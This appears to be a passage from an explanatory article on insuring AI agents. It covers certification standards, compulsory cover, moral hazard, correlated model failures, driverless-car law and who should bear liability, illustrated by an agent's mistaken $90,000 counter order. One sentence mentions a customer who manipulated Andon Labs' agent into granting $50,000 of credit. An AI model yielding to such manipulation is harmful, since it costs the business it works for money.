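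CSIS gives no premiums for these products, so it is hard to judge whether a small firm could afford them. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to cover generative AI. But insurers might need to charge far more than an extra 10%.

### AIUC-1 and audited controls

AIUC makes its cover conditional on certification under AIUC-1, its own standard for the safety and reliability of agents. To be certified, a company must install specified controls and pass an outside evaluator's tests, which are repeated every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

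Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards, using false output as an example. AIUC-1 requires filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and the certificate depends on test results. ISO 42001, a general management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, doesn't mention false output and only requires the company to define and document how it checks its system. The kitchen firm would need a written procedure for checking orders under ISO 42001, while under AIUC-1 it would need to show that the agent read, say, 198 of 200 test drawings correctly. An insurer can use those test results to set a price.

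AIUC sells insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025), so it benefits commercially if this approach spreads. The comparison's lead author and two co-authors work there. They disclose this and list AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as its cost to companies and its frequent changes. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to set strict tests, but if it also sells certificates, it has a reason to let customers pass. Comparing claims from certified and uncertified companies would show whether the tests predict losses.

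### The case for making cover compulsory

The main argument for compulsory insurance is that it helps compensate victims. It could pay the hotel's $200,000 even if the kitchen firm couldn't pay a court judgment. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) compares it to compulsory motor insurance, which gives victims a minimum level of protection, and recommends it for some uses of AI.

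Premiums can also give firms a reason to take care. Suppose the kitchen firm has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, so a fair premium for full cover is $10,000. If software that checks each order against the drawing cuts that chance to 1%, the fair premium falls to $2,000. The firm saves money by installing the software if it costs less than $8,000 a year.

Insurers might inspect agents where no public inspector does. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers have a market incentive to reduce risks, because lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Trout and colleagues give the example of American anaesthetists, whose insurers pooled claims records. Doctors used these records to develop safer practices, and adopting those practices earned premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one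 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed.

The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, credits cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security across many companies. CSIS cites a contrary study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and rarely held companies to their answers. Both accounts could be partly right, since a questionnaire may lead a company to buy security software without showing whether anyone uses it properly. Compulsory insurance could weaken these checks further if companies that want only a certificate choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. A law requiring insurance would therefore also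 need to set a minimum standard of inspection.

### Sparse data and weaker incentives

An insurer needs to know how often losses happen. Suppose it covers 100 similar agents for a year and one causes a $200,000 loss. The observed rate is 1%, but with so little data the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the fair premium per agent anywhere from about $50 to nearly $11,000. By the time the insurer has collected more data, the developer may have replaced the model.

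Trout and colleagues propose supplementing claims records with test results, and point out that insurers have previously priced a new technology with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. The insurers' estimate later proved roughly right. But there were few reactors, and the insurers employed engineers who inspected each site. Inspecting every kitchen firm's agent that closely would cost more than the premium.

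If an insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same. With equal numbers of the $2,000 and $10,000 risks above, it would charge each firm $6,000. Careful firms would probably decline, leaving the insurer with the careless ones, a problem called adverse selection. Compulsory insurance keeps careful firms in the pool, but each then pays $4,000 a year towards other firms' carelessness and gets no discount for its own precautions.

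A customer with full cover has little reason to be careful, a problem that Shavell described and economists call moral hazard. If the firm must pay the first $25,000 of a $200,000 claim, it has some reason to check orders, but only an eighth as much as if it had to pay the whole claim. An insurer can also require an approval gate, but then it has to verify that someone reads the requests. Decision logs would help, provided the insurer doesn't discourage customers from keeping them. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

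### A thousand risks or one risk a thousand times

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If the failures are independent, there will be more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $2 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

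Now suppose all 1,000 agents are copies of one model with the same settings, and a hidden fault has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail at once. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the insurer receives no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in claims in the other year.

| | Independent agents | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
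| Money the insurer should have ready | $2 million | $100 million |
| Extra capital beyond $1 million in premiums | $1 million | $99 million |
| Annual cost of that capital, at 10% | $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| Premium per customer | $1,100 | $10,900 |

The second group pays almost ten times as much for the same average risk. If the insurer charged $1,100 and kept only $2 million, it could pay only two cents per dollar of claims in the year of the fault. Another 1,000 copies would make this worse, but adding independent agents would make claims more predictable.

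Real agents fall between these cases. Three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers. But those customers give their agents different instructions and permissions, and most developers have a backup model from another provider. A faulty update might lead one company's agent to misread drawings while another company's agent, which only answers emails, works normally. Even so, a small chance of a shared failure greatly increases the capital an insurer needs.

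Specialist insurers currently reduce their exposure by setting low coverage limits and excluding large outages at model providers. A law that allowed such exclusions could leave victims without cover in the worst year, but banning them could drive insurers out of the market. To enforce the exclusion, the insurer has to show that the fault began with the provider, which may be impossible without good logs.

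### Insurers as gatekeepers

If a company can't legally run an agent without insurance, insurers decide who may run one. CSIS argues that insurers already have much of this power, because many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as forbidden. It acknowledges that insurers aren't accountable to voters and don't have to consider much beyond their own losses. American insurance regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, but generally don't tell them which risks to cover.

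If insurers refused to cover AI agents, small firms would suffer most, because large ones could set aside their own money for claims. Lawmakers could let companies post a bond or prove that they have enough assets instead of buying insurance, although that also favours rich companies. They could also require insurers to share the customers that no insurer wants, as many American states do for high-risk drivers. This keeps insurance available to those customers, but if regulators hold down the premiums, careful customers pay for the risky ones.

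### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the closest working comparison to AI agents, because their software makes decisions that can injure strangers. Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. As software replaces the driver, Weil and colleagues expect liability to move from drivers to manufacturers and software companies, which are better able to cover losses themselves.

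California's Vehicle Code already requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance before they test or deploy driverless cars on public roads. Compliance is easy to check, and a rich company doesn't have to buy a policy. But the amount doesn't reflect the risk, since it is the same for ten cars as for 10,000. A single minimum capital requirement for every Delaware AI company has the same problem.

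Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first. If the car injures a cyclist while driving itself, the cyclist can claim from the insurer without proving whether the owner, the carmaker or a software supplier was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the owner skipped an important software update, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can try to recover the money from the owner.

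The principle of paying first would suit the hotel, which doesn't care whether the agent's developer or the kitchen firm caused the mistake. Other parts of the scheme are harder to copy. The Californian and British rules cover injury and physical damage, so neither would help someone who had lost only money. A car also has a number plate and a crash leaves physical evidence, whereas the supplier, the hotel and the firm may have different records of why the counters were the wrong size.

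Financial losses are also harder to define. An insurer must distinguish an agent's error from a deal the company later regrets. A dishonest counterparty can also provoke the error, as Andon Labs' customer did when he claimed $50,000 of credit. Compulsory insurance could begin with narrow triggers, such as an order that contradicts the customer's written specification or exceeds the agent's recorded authority. A spending cap would help the insurer estimate losses on the order itself but not losses that follow from it, as when the $90,000 order for counters cost the hotel $200,000.

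### Whether developers or deployers should pay

After paying the hotel, the kitchen firm's insurer would want to recover money from the agent's developer, but the contract would probably prevent it from recovering much. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms. The main exception is for intellectual property claims. If the kitchen firm had a comparable contract and paid $1,000 a month, it could recover at most $12,000. Its insurer could recover no more than that, because an insurer normally takes over only the rights its customer had.

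British law avoids this problem for cars by basing the insurer's claim on what the carmaker owes the victim, so the owner's contract with the carmaker doesn't limit it. Copying that rule would do little for the hotel, because American and English courts often refuse to make a careless party pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. The developer may therefore owe the hotel nothing. Lawmakers would have to create that liability as well as require insurance.

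Those who want developers to pay can argue that a developer can fix a fault for thousands of customers at once, knows more about the model than a customer does and usually has more money. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, favour making developers financially responsible under existing law. She adds that few precedents settle who is responsible, and that both the developer and the user influence what a model does.

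Deployers choose the agent's job, tools, credentials and limits. The developer of the kitchen firm's agent couldn't know that nobody would check a $90,000 order for custom steel. Weil and colleagues expect that developers and providers will generally be liable when a system lacks the necessary ability or pursues the wrong goal, and that users will be liable when they misuse it or should have known its limits. Both kinds of liability could apply to the kitchen firm's wrong counters.

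For ordinary business losses, it is better to start by insuring the deployer, because the counterparty knows who the deployer is and the deployer can set the agent's limits. But if developers can use contracts to avoid nearly all the cost, deployers' premiums will pay for faults that only developers can fix. A law could let the deployer's insurer recover a share of the loss from the developer when logs and tests trace it to the model.

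### CSIS's four proposals

CSIS doesn't propose compulsory insurance. It wants the American government to make insurers more willing to sell cover:

- The federal standards agency NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures anonymously and with some legal protection, while a new law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
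- State insurance regulators would form a working group with federal agencies. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI.
- Congress would prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses. Developers or their insurers would pay first, an industry fund would pay next, and the government would cover what remained.
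- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards, and courts would give weight to the results.

The second proposal would help the kitchen firm soonest, because the firm would know before the wrong order whether its professional policy covered the agent. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would then exclude AI, but their customers could look for cover elsewhere.

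CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which the government backstop would begin after about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If that fund held $20 billion, a $30 billion disaster would cost the government $9.5 billion. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI risks cannot be insured are exaggerated, since insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a specialist market is developing. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never be used and would cost nothing. That overlooks the possibility that a free guarantee would lead companies to take larger risks, even though the private layers give the industry a reason to prevent losses.

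The verification proposal has made the most progress in legislatures. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five licensed verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, also paid for CSIS's report. Gabriel Weil, the lead author of the 2024 insurance study, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would deter bribery and negligence, but a developer could still choose the most lenient verifier. Letting the insurer choose would weaken the incentive to pick a lenient one, because the insurer would have to pay if the agent failed.
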